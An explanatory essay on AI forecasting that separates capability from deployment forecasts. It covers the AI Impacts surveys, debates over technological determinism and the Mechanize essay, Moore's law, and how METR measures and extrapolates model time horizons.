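# Forecasting AI capability trends separately from how AI is deployed

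## What capability forecasts and deployment forecasts predict

Most forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) concern either capability or deployment. A capability forecast predicts what an AI system will be able to do when tested under stated conditions, whether or not anyone uses it for that. A deployment forecast predicts when firms, public bodies or product makers will start using a system, and for how much of the work. Release to customers is the first step of deployment. Diffusion, the spread and deepening of use across an economy, comes after release and can take much longer. Developers also use their own models, including unreleased ones, and this is called internal deployment.

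Researchers make both kinds of forecast by surveying experts, extending trends, modeling investment and computing power, or reading the odds on prediction markets. Many project capability as a trend that will continue whatever society decides, and treat deployment as the part that laws, prices and customers can still change. This division may be reasonable, but judging it requires knowing what each forecast predicts, and published forecasts are often vague about that.

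### Three stages in the life of one system

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish three events that forecasters tend to treat as one. A capability exists once a system first has it, most likely inside the company that built the system. Operational deployment comes when people have built the capability into widely used products or workflows, but before it broadly affects society. Societal transformation begins when AI measurably affects productivity, labor markets, national security or international relations on a significant scale.

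The US developer Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24, 2025. The model already had its capabilities inside the company before then, but outsiders don't know since what date. In December, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated that the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person nearly five hours. This measure is called the model's time horizon, and capability forecasters often extend its trend. Release made operational deployment possible, but when that happens depends on how soon other firms rebuild their routines around the model, which no test of the model can reveal. Evidence of societal transformation would be different again, such as a change in the output or employment of programmers. Because several models are in use at once, an economist could hardly attribute such a change to this one.

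Sarma and colleagues doubt that a controlled test can always establish that a capability exists. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, demonstrate narrow performance, and the broad abilities that matter most may not show up in a laboratory. This is a reason to define "capability" in a forecast by a named test and a named harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. Defining it this way narrows the forecast but lets someone score it.

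Forecasts that seem to disagree are often about different stages. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 may both be right. (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide the stages differently, into new methods, the products built on them, and adoption.) The stages also call for different responses. A dangerous capability can do harm before anyone deploys it widely, so security measures have to be timed to capability, while education and labor policy can wait for signs in the economy.

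### Three claims that people run together

The separate-targets claim is that capability and deployment are different quantities and need different forecasts. It is hard to dispute, but people who accept it often accept two more claims without much argument. The fixed-path claim is that general capability would advance in much the same way under different social choices. The one-way claim is that deployment depends on capability but not the reverse.

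An example with invented numbers shows how a forecaster can accept the separate-targets claim and reject the others. In 2026, she expects some software system to match qualified accountants on a fixed set of tax returns by 2028, and half of small firms in Germany to rely on such systems by 2036. She accepts the separate-targets claim because she forecasts the two events separately. She rejects the fixed-path claim because she would move the 2028 date to 2031 if governments capped the computing that goes into any one model. She also believes that developers fund new models largely from sales of current ones, so slow adoption by firms would delay the test date to 2030 even without a cap. She therefore rejects the one-way claim too. None of this gives her a reason to merge the two questions, but her 2028 forecast does depend on assumptions about policy and sales.

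The fixed-path claim is stronger than the one-way claim and implies most of it, because if no social choice affects capability much, then choices about deployment do not either. The one-way claim does not imply the fixed-path claim, because capability might not depend at all on how many firms use AI and still respond to export controls on chips or a cut in research funding.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields, and it rises as researchers improve their methods. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. A developer that uses 10 times the training compute of the base year, with methods that get the same result from a third of the compute, has 10 × 3 = 30 times the effective compute. Since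 someone has to pay for the extra compute and for the research that improves the methods, a smooth upward trend in effective compute results from many spending decisions. Anyone who holds the fixed-path claim assumes that those decisions would be much the same in other circumstances.

The claim that capability affects deployment but not the reverse may fail inside AI developers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that AI systems' share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. If this use of AI speeds up research at all, decisions about internal deployment affect the next model's capability. The share of code doesn't measure research speed, so it doesn't show how large the effect is.

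Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, forecasts capability and deployment separately. In *My AI Opinions* he gives a 50% chance that by 2034 there will be AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He then gives a 50% chance that the "diffusion gap", the time from that point until AI actually does half of those jobs, will be under ten years. Because the thresholds differ (90% for what AI could do, 50% for what it does), his gap is shorter than a like-for-like lag would be. But he also lists the use of AI in AI research as a reason capability might arrive early, and calls it one of the biggest blank spots in his model. This casts doubt on the claim that capability affects deployment but not the reverse.

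### A 69-year gap that is not a deployment lag

Loosely defined targets do the most harm when readers subtract one forecast from another. The best-known case comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which was answered by 2,778 people who had published at six leading research venues in the previous year, about 15% of those contacted. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047 and of "full automation of labor" by 2116.

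Grace and colleagues calculated these median dates from three pairs of a year and a probability that each respondent supplied. They fitted a curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The median date is the year in which the average reaches 50%. If three respondents put the chance by 2047 at 90%, 50% and 10%, the average would be 50%, although only one of them thought the odds were even.

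The forecast dates of 2047 and 2116 seem to put 69 years between machines that can do every task and machines that do every job. A natural reading is that society will need this long to adopt the technology. Sarma and colleagues read the gap this way in their summary, writing that full automation of labor "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz seems to have read the numbers similarly. In *AI Impacts Survey*, he asked whether the respondents really expected people to have AI that does everything better and then leave it unused for several generations.

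The wording of the questions does not support this reading. Respondents saw high-level machine intelligence defined as the point when machines without human help "can accomplish every task" better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor was defined as the point when "machines could be built" to do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues give the same wording in the October 2025 journal version of the paper. Both questions therefore belong to the stage in RAND's own scheme at which a capability exists.

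Sarma and colleagues disclose that language models drafted most of their prose and that people then checked it. Their dates for this survey match the originals, but their remark about deployment does not. Nor does a passage in which they attribute to the survey an older definition of high-level machine intelligence, from Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, under which machines need only do most professions as well as a typical human. They are much more accurate in the same passage when they list the 69 years among the effects of how researchers frame a question.

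One group of respondents answered the question about tasks (1,714 answers) and another answered the question about occupations (774 answers), so no respondent forecast the 69-year lag between the two dates. Katja Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that the organization assigned such questions at random. Randomly assigned groups should hold similar views on average, so the difference has to come mainly from the questions.

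Grace and colleagues say they do not know what in the questions produced the gap. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. The people asked about occupations first had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and to think of a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about concrete jobs may make automation look harder. In the preprint, the researchers also suggested that some respondents had physical work in mind only when they thought of occupations, or had read adoption into the occupations question despite its wording. The journal version's discussion of the gap omits these suggestions. Some answers may therefore partly reflect expectations about deployment. Nobody has measured how much, and without knowing that, one cannot use the gap to estimate the lag between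 capability and deployment.

The format of a question can affect forecasts almost as much as its subject. Respondents who named the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a given probability had a 50% date 17 years away, while the date was 34 years away for those who gave the probability for fixed years.

AI Impacts published a fourth wave in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, the 1,580 respondents in the analysis moved both dates earlier. The table compares their answers with those from the earlier waves. The forecast dates for the earlier waves come from Grace and colleagues, and the gaps are calculated by subtraction.

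| Survey fielded | High-level machine intelligence, 50% | Full automation of labor, 50% | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The gap grew by 29 years between 2016 and 2022 and then shrank by 35 in little more than a year, which would be odd if it reflected a considered view of how slowly society adopts machines. Portfolio reports that the researchers still cannot explain why it is so large. The 2042 date also has limits, because the response rate was 10%, people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, and the answers were more than 18 months old when published.

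The two questions are more useful when treated as two measurements of the same thing. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* does this for the 2023 answers and estimates a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations becomes feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. On this reading, the decades between those dates reflect uncertainty about capability.

Even the 2047 date is a conditional forecast, one that holds only if a stated decision or event occurs, because Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume undisrupted science. The same survey covered 39 single tasks, such as folding laundry, and counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories "could implement it in less than a year if they chose to". Feasibility in this sense still depends on the earlier choices that gave the laboratory its money, staff and chips, even though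 it doesn't depend on whether the laboratory chooses to implement the task. When asked to imagine the past decade with half as much funding, researcher effort or growth in training data, or with a smaller fall in the cost of computing, respondents judged that each change would have substantially reduced progress. Many answered 0% or 100%, which suggests that some misunderstood the question. The answers are therefore weak evidence against the fixed-path claim, but the survey provides no evidence for it.

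### How to pose the question

*Forecasting AI Progress*, a research agenda by Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), says that forecasting targets usually have to be well specified and possible to evaluate unambiguously. Its example of a successful forecast comes from chess. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onward, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would surpass champion Garry Kasparov's level in 1997.

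Human-level AI is harder to define, but a forecasting question can specify the tasks, the threshold and the comparison group instead of referring to "every task". In a 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), researchers asked when machines would collectively perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. They took the tasks from O*NET, a database of occupations. Deployment questions can be just as exact. Portfolio reports that experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate was 10%.

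Sarma and colleagues observe that prediction platforms have to choose criteria that someone can verify, that these are narrower than what most people mean by human-level AI, and that the resulting dates are probably earlier for that reason. Precise criteria still seem worth using, as long as nobody quotes the date without them. A forecasting question is reasonably well specified if it answers the following.

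- Which system? It may be one named model or any model at all. Say whether unreleased models count and which harness they may use.
- Which test, or which use? A test needs a pass mark, a comparison group and a limit on cost. A use needs an activity, the share of it that AI must do, and a rule for cases where a person still checks the result.
- Where? For capability this means the conditions, a laboratory or a working office. For deployment it means a country, an industry or a single company.
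- By when? Give a date, and name the source that will settle the answer.

The question of full automation of labor can then be split in two. The first question is whether, by the end of 2040, any AI system will have outperformed the median paid worker at lower cost on 90% of O*NET tasks, in tests by an independent body. The second is whether, by the same date, AI systems will do 90% of O*NET tasks in US workplaces without a person, according to a named official survey. If the same people answer both questions for a range of dates, the difference between their answers gives a forecast of the lag between capability and deployment.

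## Does technology follow a path that choices cannot change?

The claim that AI follows a fixed path is a form of an older family of views called technological determinism. Determinists hold, roughly, that technology develops by its own logic and that societies adapt to it more than they direct it. The view contains at least four claims, about which technologies eventually appear, in what order, when, and in what form. A determinist about the telephone might say that every industrial society would eventually have had one, that it had to follow the telegraph, that it had to arrive in the 1870s, or that it had to carry speech as an electric current in a wire. Someone can accept some of these claims and reject others.

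Knowing that a technology will appear eventually isn't enough to forecast when it will appear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a technology has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year if it hasn't arrived already. The chance that it arrives within 75 years is over 99.9%, and within five years it is 41%. If a policy change halves the yearly chance to 5%, the 75-year chance only falls to 98%, so a historian might still call the technology inevitable, but the five-year chance falls to 23%. Knowing the order of inventions doesn't help much either, because if invention B has to follow invention A, the date of A gives an earliest date for B but no latest one.

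### The argument from Mechanize

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) is one of the boldest recent statements of the fixed-path claim. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. They compare humanity to a stream that runs down into a valley whatever people put in its way. No matter what anyone chooses now, they expect humanity to develop much the same technologies, in a similar order and "in roughly the same way".

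Proponents of a fixed path argue that each invention rests on earlier ones, so inventions form a tree of dependencies that nobody designed. Inventors who have never heard of each other often make the same invention at about the same time, which suggests that inventions come soon after their prerequisites. Societies without contact arrive at the same basic technologies, which suggests that most problems have few efficient solutions. Proponents add that attempts to hold back a technology have failed when it offered quick and overwhelming advantages. They expect AI that replaces workers outright to offer such advantages, because a firm could have a thousand robots clean a thousand rooms without putting a person in any of them. They conclude that somebody will build it, and that the only choice left is whether to hasten it or wait for others to do so.

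The sentence quoted above covers which technologies appear, their order and their form, but not their dates. Barnett and colleagues concede that dates can move. They say that barriers will delay a technology without preventing it, and they end by advertising jobs to engineers who want to speed things up. So even a reader who accepts every step of the argument can't get a date from it. The steps are still worth checking, because a forecaster who has to defend a date will be tempted to use them, especially the claim that inventions come soon after their prerequisites.

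Luke Drago answers the essay section by section in *Technocalvinism*. Like the founders of Mechanize, he has a commercial interest in the dispute, because he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models that each serve one person.

### Inventions that people made more than once

The strongest evidence for the Mechanize argument is probably the record of simultaneous inventions. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to smelt aluminum in 1886. Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly ran his first jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle in Britain ran his in April. Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a telephone patent on the same day in 1876 that Elisha Gray's lawyer filed papers for an almost identical design.

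Sociologists have collected cases of independent discovery for over a century. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas asked in 1922 whether inventions are inevitable, and Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* puts their list at nearly 150 cases. *Social Change*, an early analysis of Ogburn's theory, summarizes his view that invention is inevitable because the existing culture supplies the inventor with materials and concepts. Merton (1963) remarked that lawyers, engineers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had all been pointing out independent discoveries, or "multiples", for a century and a half.

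In 1961, Robert Merton proposed that all discoveries are in principle multiples, meaning discoveries that several people make, and that the ones made only once need a special explanation. The blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts his argument, which used the work of the scientist Henry Cavendish. Many of Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death, and other people made them again. Merton reasoned that the qualities of one mind can't explain a discovery that several minds make.

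Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tested the idea on more than 40 million journal articles. They counted papers as multiples if each had independently displaced the same earlier work, meaning roughly that later researchers cited the new paper instead of the old one. This is a proxy, since two papers can replace the same reference without containing the same discovery. On this measure, breakthroughs tend to come as multiples, as Merton expected. But the number of discoverers per discovery has a long tail, which doesn't fit the Poisson model that Li and colleagues attribute to him.

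The shape of this distribution affects how much we can infer from a list of multiples. In a Poisson model, researchers make ripe discoveries independently and at random. If the average number of discoverers in some period is m, the chance of exactly k discoverers is mᵏe⁻ᵐ/k!. With m = 1, 37% of ripe discoveries have no discoverer in the period, 37% have one, and 26% have two or more. Suppose instead that half of the discoveries are fashionable, with an average of 1.9 discoverers, and half are neglected, with an average of 0.1. The overall average is still one, and multiples rise only slightly, to 29% of ripe discoveries, but the share that nobody makes rises from 37% to 53%. Ogburn and Thomas could list only discoveries that somebody had made, so even a long list is compatible with many possible discoveries that nobody made.

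Multiples also provide narrower evidence than a forecaster of AI usually needs. If Bell had never lived, Gray would have had a telephone at about the same time. This shows what happens when one inventor is missing, but not what happens when the conditions that both inventors share are different. Hall and Héroult both used electrolysis, so a shortage of electric current would presumably have delayed them both. Similarly, the existence of several AI developers is a good reason to think that one of them could quit without much effect on the date of a capability, but it's no reason to think that a law or a chip shortage affecting them all would have as little effect.

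In an example from AI, Barnett and colleagues infer from the revenue of the chip maker NVIDIA that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, which suggests that developers use computing power soon after they can get it. But NVIDIA's revenue reflects what its customers chose to buy, and the two-year interval can't show that they had to buy that much by 2020.

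### The chips that happened to exist

The longer history of that computing power fits the Mechanize argument less well. Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) is named for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even though it may be no better than its rivals. Her main example is deep learning, the method behind current AI. By her account, researchers invented backpropagation, the procedure that adjusts a neural network to reduce its errors, in 1963 and reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. Most of the other components existed by the end of the 1980s, but deep networks weren't widely accepted until about three decades after most of this work.

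Hooker blames the delay largely on chips. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which is fast when many multiplications run at once. Ordinary processors worked through instructions one after another and moved data to and from memory through a single channel. Researchers said in the early 1980s that they needed massive parallelism, and several groups then built special machines. Most of these suited other kinds of AI better, and without a consumer market, sales could not cover the cost of developing them. Video game players, however, created demand for graphics processors (GPUs), which do many simple calculations in parallel, and in the 2000s researchers began to train networks on them. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 conventional processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later another group did the same task with two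 such cores and four GPUs.

So the three inventions of backpropagation did not determine when anything that depended on it would arrive. A determinist can reply that games, or some other market, would eventually have produced parallel chips. That may be correct, since Hooker admits that it's hard to establish whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. But the reply supports only the claim that deep learning would arrive eventually, and the delay lasted decades. Programmable computers were delayed even longer. Charles Babbage designed one in 1837 but couldn't get parts made precisely enough, and Hooker notes that others rediscovered his main ideas about a century later.

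Chips can also influence the form of AI. Capsule networks, a design meant to fix known weaknesses in how networks process images, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about current chips, which manufacturers optimize for transformers, the design behind most language models. Alternatives such as text diffusion might be better in the long run but lack efficient hardware. Researchers can also influence chips. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms for chips that aren't yet widely available, because this helps create a market for those chips.

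For a capability forecast, the design of an AI system often matters less than when it reaches a given level of capability. Someone predicting a test score needs to consider the choice between designs only if the neglected design would have improved at a different rate.

### Isolated societies and missing wheels

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found a civilization that had developed separately from his own for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues list what the Aztecs and the Spanish had in common, including irrigation, rectangular street grids, the concept of zero, currency, tax bureaucracies and standing armies. They add that separate civilizations also developed metallurgy, writing and the wheel.

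Drago points out that the wheel is an awkward example for the view that technology follows a fixed path. Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but didn't use carts or wagons, although they built long, straight roads. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable animals, but Drago doubts it, because people could have pushed handcarts and wheelbarrows. Whatever the reason, the case is weak evidence against the claim that inventions will appear, and stronger evidence against the assumption that people will use an efficient invention once they have it. Asterisk's *the universal tech tree*, about a project to map the history of inventions, gives a similarly surprising example in revolvers, which already existed in the 1500s.

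Two of Drago's other cases are more direct evidence about when technologies appear. In the second century BC, Greeks built a geared device that tracked the movements of the heavens, and nobody is known to have made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. The Romans made an extremely durable concrete, and the recipe was lost for nearly two millennia. If inventions reliably came soon after their prerequisites, gaps of this length would be hard to explain. Barnett and colleagues could answer that both technologies did come back. Drago replies that this makes the theory unfalsifiable, since no delay would count against it. He is right about the claim that technologies appear eventually, but a claim that they appear within 20 years of their prerequisites could be tested, and these cases would count against it.

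In *No True Scotland*, Maas agrees that recent history is a better guide to the present than ancient and premodern societies, but he sees no principled way to exclude them. He mentions Cahokia, a complex and hierarchical society that had no writing, and the stick charts that Polynesian navigators used as memory aids. If only societies with writing, monuments and armies count as real civilizations, then all civilizations converged on these things by definition. Maas adds that much of the record is missing. In the second century, for example, the Kushan built wooden towers at least 400 feet high in what is now Peshawar, which burned down after lightning strikes. Lost records may hide convergence as easily as divergence, so they are a reason to be less sure of either view.

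The number of possible inventions also makes a single path less likely. If inventors combine existing components, 100 components give 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and nobody tries them all. Clancy, in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, argues that people explore this space haphazardly, and that ideas that gain an early lead, often by accident, then attract more money and talent. But he also thinks the role of accident is limited, because the useful combinations may be few, different routes can lead to the same laws of nature, and human inventors, unlike biological evolution, can look ahead. He concludes that major technologies tend to appear eventually in some form, but that policy can greatly affect their timing, order and details. This seems about right, and it supports Barnett and colleagues' claim about which technologies appear while undermining most of their other claims.

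### Attempts to hold a technology back

Barnett and colleagues say the real test of human control is whether people can control a technology that offers something irreplaceable. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored the printing press without stopping Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States treated strong encryption as a munition in the 1990s but gave up within five years. Many countries built nuclear weapons despite international efforts to limit their spread.

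In most of these cases the invention already existed, and governments tried and failed to control who used it, which in AI terms is diffusion. These failures give little reason to treat capability as fixed. If anything, they suggest that deployment is less open to choice than forecasters usually assume.

Two well-known cases of restraint seem to show that choices can change technology's path. The United States nearly ended the growth of nuclear power, and no country has developed human cloning. Barnett and colleagues answer that nuclear power had substitutes that were almost as cheap, so the country sacrificed little by giving it up. Cloning, they say, would take decades or centuries to yield a competitive advantage, and only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. These explanations are reasonable, but a forecaster who had expected cloned children within ten years of feasibility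 would still have been wrong, even if one generation is too short a test of the long-run claim. Many current AI forecasts look ahead less than the five years that the failed encryption policy lasted.

Drago objects that Barnett and colleagues quietly narrow their claim. They first say that technologies in general emerge once the conditions are in place, but later say this only of technologies with overwhelming advantages. If the only sign of an overwhelming advantage is that restraint failed, the narrower claim can't be wrong. A determinist could fix this by specifying in advance which technologies qualify and the size of their advantage.

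Drago also argues that people can create substitutes that make it easier to forgo a technology. Fossil fuels had no good competitor for a long time. Governments then subsidized renewable energy before it was profitable, its cost fell as production grew, and it now competes on price. The Apollo program sped up the development of technologies that had no ordinary market, and it was an early customer for makers of integrated circuits. These cases show that deliberate effort can change the order and timing of inventions, but not that a society can do without something that has no substitute. Drago says he can't guarantee that AI designed to assist workers will remain competitive with AI that replaces them.

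His account of AI itself is only partly convincing. He points out that Google chose to publish the paper that introduced the transformer, that donors who expected no return funded OpenAI at the start, and that most people at OpenAI didn't expect ChatGPT to succeed when the company decided to release it. He infers that these choices brought general AI decades closer, and cites a tenfold shortening of expert timelines since 2020. But experts may have shortened their timelines because their earlier estimates were wrong, and such a correction wouldn't show what would have happened under other choices. Not all experts changed their estimates that much, either. In the AI Impacts surveys, the median date for high-level machine intelligence was 38 years away in 2022 and 24 years away in 2023.

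### Competition as the source of the pattern

Both sides have good examples, as one would expect if each is right about a different scale. The political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed in 2015 that determinists and their critics can both be correct under different conditions, most importantly at different scales of analysis. The critics he had in mind are mostly constructivists, who study how groups with different interests shape a technology. Someone who follows one laboratory over five years will see arguments, accidents and choices, while someone who compares many states over several centuries may see them all acquire guns, factories and tax offices.

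Dafoe also proposed a mechanism, which he called military–economic adaptationism. States and firms compete, and those that decline a technology with large military or economic benefits lose ground, copy their rivals or disappear. People can choose freely at every step and the system will still drift, without anyone intending it, toward whatever helps its members compete.

This explanation is more useful to a forecaster than the metaphor of a stream because it holds only under certain conditions. It predicts that where competition weakens, a society can decline or postpone a useful technology with little disadvantage, societies will differ more from one another, and local politics and taste will explain more of what they build. One of Drago's examples fits this prediction. Large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed a bureaucratic state, and he attributes this to their lack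 of the kind of competition that produced states elsewhere. The example is a weak test because he doesn't measure competition independently of whether a state developed.

Very few states or large firms disappear within five years, so over that period competition must shape AI mainly through fear of falling behind. That fear depends on what people believe about their rivals, so an agreement or a change in those beliefs could weaken it quickly. Rivals also gain an advantage mostly by using a technology, so if competition keeps AI capability on its path, it does so because deployment brings an advantage or because people expect it to. This makes it difficult to defend the fixed-path claim with Dafoe's mechanism and also hold the one-way claim.

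### A trend that people planned to meet

AI forecasters more often rely on a trend than on a theory of history, and the model for such trends is Moore's law. In 1965, the engineer Gordon Moore published an article about how many components would fit on a chip. In its usual form, the law is that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Over 50 years this makes 25 doublings, or a factor of about 34 million, and a trend that stays steady for so long looks like a fact of nature.

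The chip industry was trying to keep Moore's law on a straight line. Hooker writes that Moore made the prediction because he thought it would sell more chips. Once it held, chip makers could count on predictable profits and avoided riskier designs. From the 1990s, the industry also published shared roadmaps of what future chips would have to achieve. A firm that expects its rivals to double their transistor count in two years has to plan for the same. If it falls behind schedule, it can add engineers, and if it gets ahead, it has less reason to hurry. These corrections make the trend look smoother than it would if nobody were aiming at it.

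Such a line can stay straight even when the effort behind it changes enormously. Mark Fisher and John Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others that research productivity halves about every 13 years across many fields. At that rate, an industry that improves by the same percentage every year for 50 years needs about 14 times as much research effort at the end as at the start (2 to the power of 50/13). Someone has to decide to pay for that increase, and if the industry stopped raising its research budget, the line would bend, although nothing in the earlier data would have predicted this.

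Plans alone can't sustain a trend. Hooker describes Moore's law as ending, and no roadmap can make transistors shrink if physics doesn't allow it. Still, Moore's law shows that a trend can be reliable and also depend on choice. A forecaster in 1985 would have done well to extend the line, and would have gone wrong only by concluding that it would continue even if chip makers stopped trying to meet it.

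Expectations may sustain AI progress in a similar way. The political scientists Fisher and Severini divide participants in the debate about AI's future into transformationalists and skeptics. Strong transformationalists think continued development will inevitably change society profoundly, while weak ones think this is likely if current trends continue and superintelligence is feasible. Weak skeptics also forecast long-run technological change but prefer other models. Strong skeptics think such forecasts are meaningless or a waste of effort. In their account, the camps disagree less about engineering than about whether machines can be intelligent, how far ahead anyone can predict, and whether innovations will outpace the obstacles to further innovation.

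Both camps have made poor forecasts from curves. The historian Henry Adams extrapolated the growth of coal extraction in the 1900s and expected the pace of progress to approach "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Theodore Modis, a skeptic who thinks most growth follows an S-curve and levels off, fitted one to internet use in the early 2000s and got a ceiling of about 72%. Fisher and Severini put current use in the United States at about 92%. (Modis had called his figure notional.)

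Fisher and Severini also argue that belief in inevitability is self-reinforcing. If enough powerful competitors believe that someone is bound to build human-level AI, each has a reason to get there first, and their race may make the belief true. This is plausible, and Moore's law is self-reinforcing in the same way. They are less convincing when they say that anyone who expects such AI soon must assume exponential progress over the long run. Forecasting a test score two years ahead only requires assuming that the people who produce the trend will keep producing it for those two years.

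### When to assume a fixed path for now

Over a short horizon, a forecaster can often assume, provisionally, that choices will not change the path of technology. Hooker puts the development of a new chip at two to three years, so a decision today about chip design will have little effect on the models that developers train next year. Some decisions, such as a pause in training or an export control, work much faster. The assumption is therefore reasonable only if no such decision is likely before the target date.

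A capability forecast is also less sensitive to any one organization's choices if several developers could reach the capability and they don't all depend on the same supplier, funder or government. Suppose three developers each have a 70% chance of passing a test by some date, independently of one another. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.3³, or 97%, and if one of them quits it is still 91%. But if there is also a 20% chance of an event that stops all three, the 97% drops to 78%, and adding developers exposed to the same event would not reduce that risk.

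A forecast of a capability trend is more reliable when developers expect a large, early advantage with no easy substitute and still see one another as rivals. They should also be able to fund the effort that the trend requires, which may be growing faster than the trend itself. The forecast should allow any method of reaching the target, because chance changes in hardware or research fashion can make a forecast about a particular design wrong.

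A forecaster in late 2026 might meet all these conditions if she expects software to match qualified accountants on a fixed set of tax returns by 2028. She should write the assumption next to the date and list the events that would invalidate it, such as a cap on training compute or a collapse in investment. She can't reuse the assumption to forecast the result of a much harder test in 2036, because most of the decisions that will determine that result haven't been made yet.

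## Projecting AI capability from trends

A forecaster can project capability in two ways. One is to extend a trend that tests have measured for several years, such as the difficulty of the tasks that models complete. The other is to project what developers put in, mainly computing power and better methods, and estimate how much capability a given amount of them will produce. Extending a measured trend is simpler because it needs no theory of why models improve. But both methods involve choices at every step, and some of these choices move the forecast date by more than a year.

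### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon measure in March 2025. To calculate it, METR needs to know how long each task takes a human. For most of 2026 it used 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each task is self-contained, and a program can check the result. METR pays skilled professionals, who have about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate, often from an expert.

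The model then attempts each task several times, and every attempt either passes or fails. METR fits a curve to the results that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. In a post on its modeling assumptions, METR (2026) gives a formula that simplifies to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a human needs, h is the model's horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, whatever the value of β. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely, and gives less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones.

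Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and β is 1. It should complete 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. If β is 0.5, the 50% horizon is still four hours, but the model reaches 80% success only on tasks of 15 minutes or less. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ greatly in how useful they are to someone who needs reliable work.

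The choice of curve can affect a model's estimated time horizon in odd ways. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 failed some tasks of only a few minutes, which made its fitted curve flatter. When a METR researcher changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change had improved its record. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier Anthropic model, the curve understated the horizon. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the model passed nearly 60% of tasks that take one to two hours, but none that take two to four, and that the fitted curve put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. METR tried several other reasonable curves and found that they lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

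A five-hour horizon refers to human working time, and models are usually several times faster, so it doesn't mean that a model works alone for five hours. The people METR times know little about the project beforehand, so they are more like new hires than experienced staff. The model's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being even on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

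### One horizon and three dates

METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, which represents a horizon that doubles at regular intervals. METR found that this line fit the models released up to March 2025 much better than steady growth by a fixed number of minutes. It rejected an S-shaped curve because growth had not slowed, and without a slowdown in the data, small differences between measurements lead to very different estimates of where growth would level off.

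In a table published in January, METR (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, with a time horizon of 320 minutes. A working month of 167 hours, or 10,020 minutes, is about 31 times as long, so reaching it would take just under five doublings. METR gives three doubling times, each from a trend line with a different start date.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Date of a 167-hour horizon |
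|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196 days | July 2028 |
| 2023 onward | 131 days | September 2027 |
| 2024 onward | 89 days | February 2027 |

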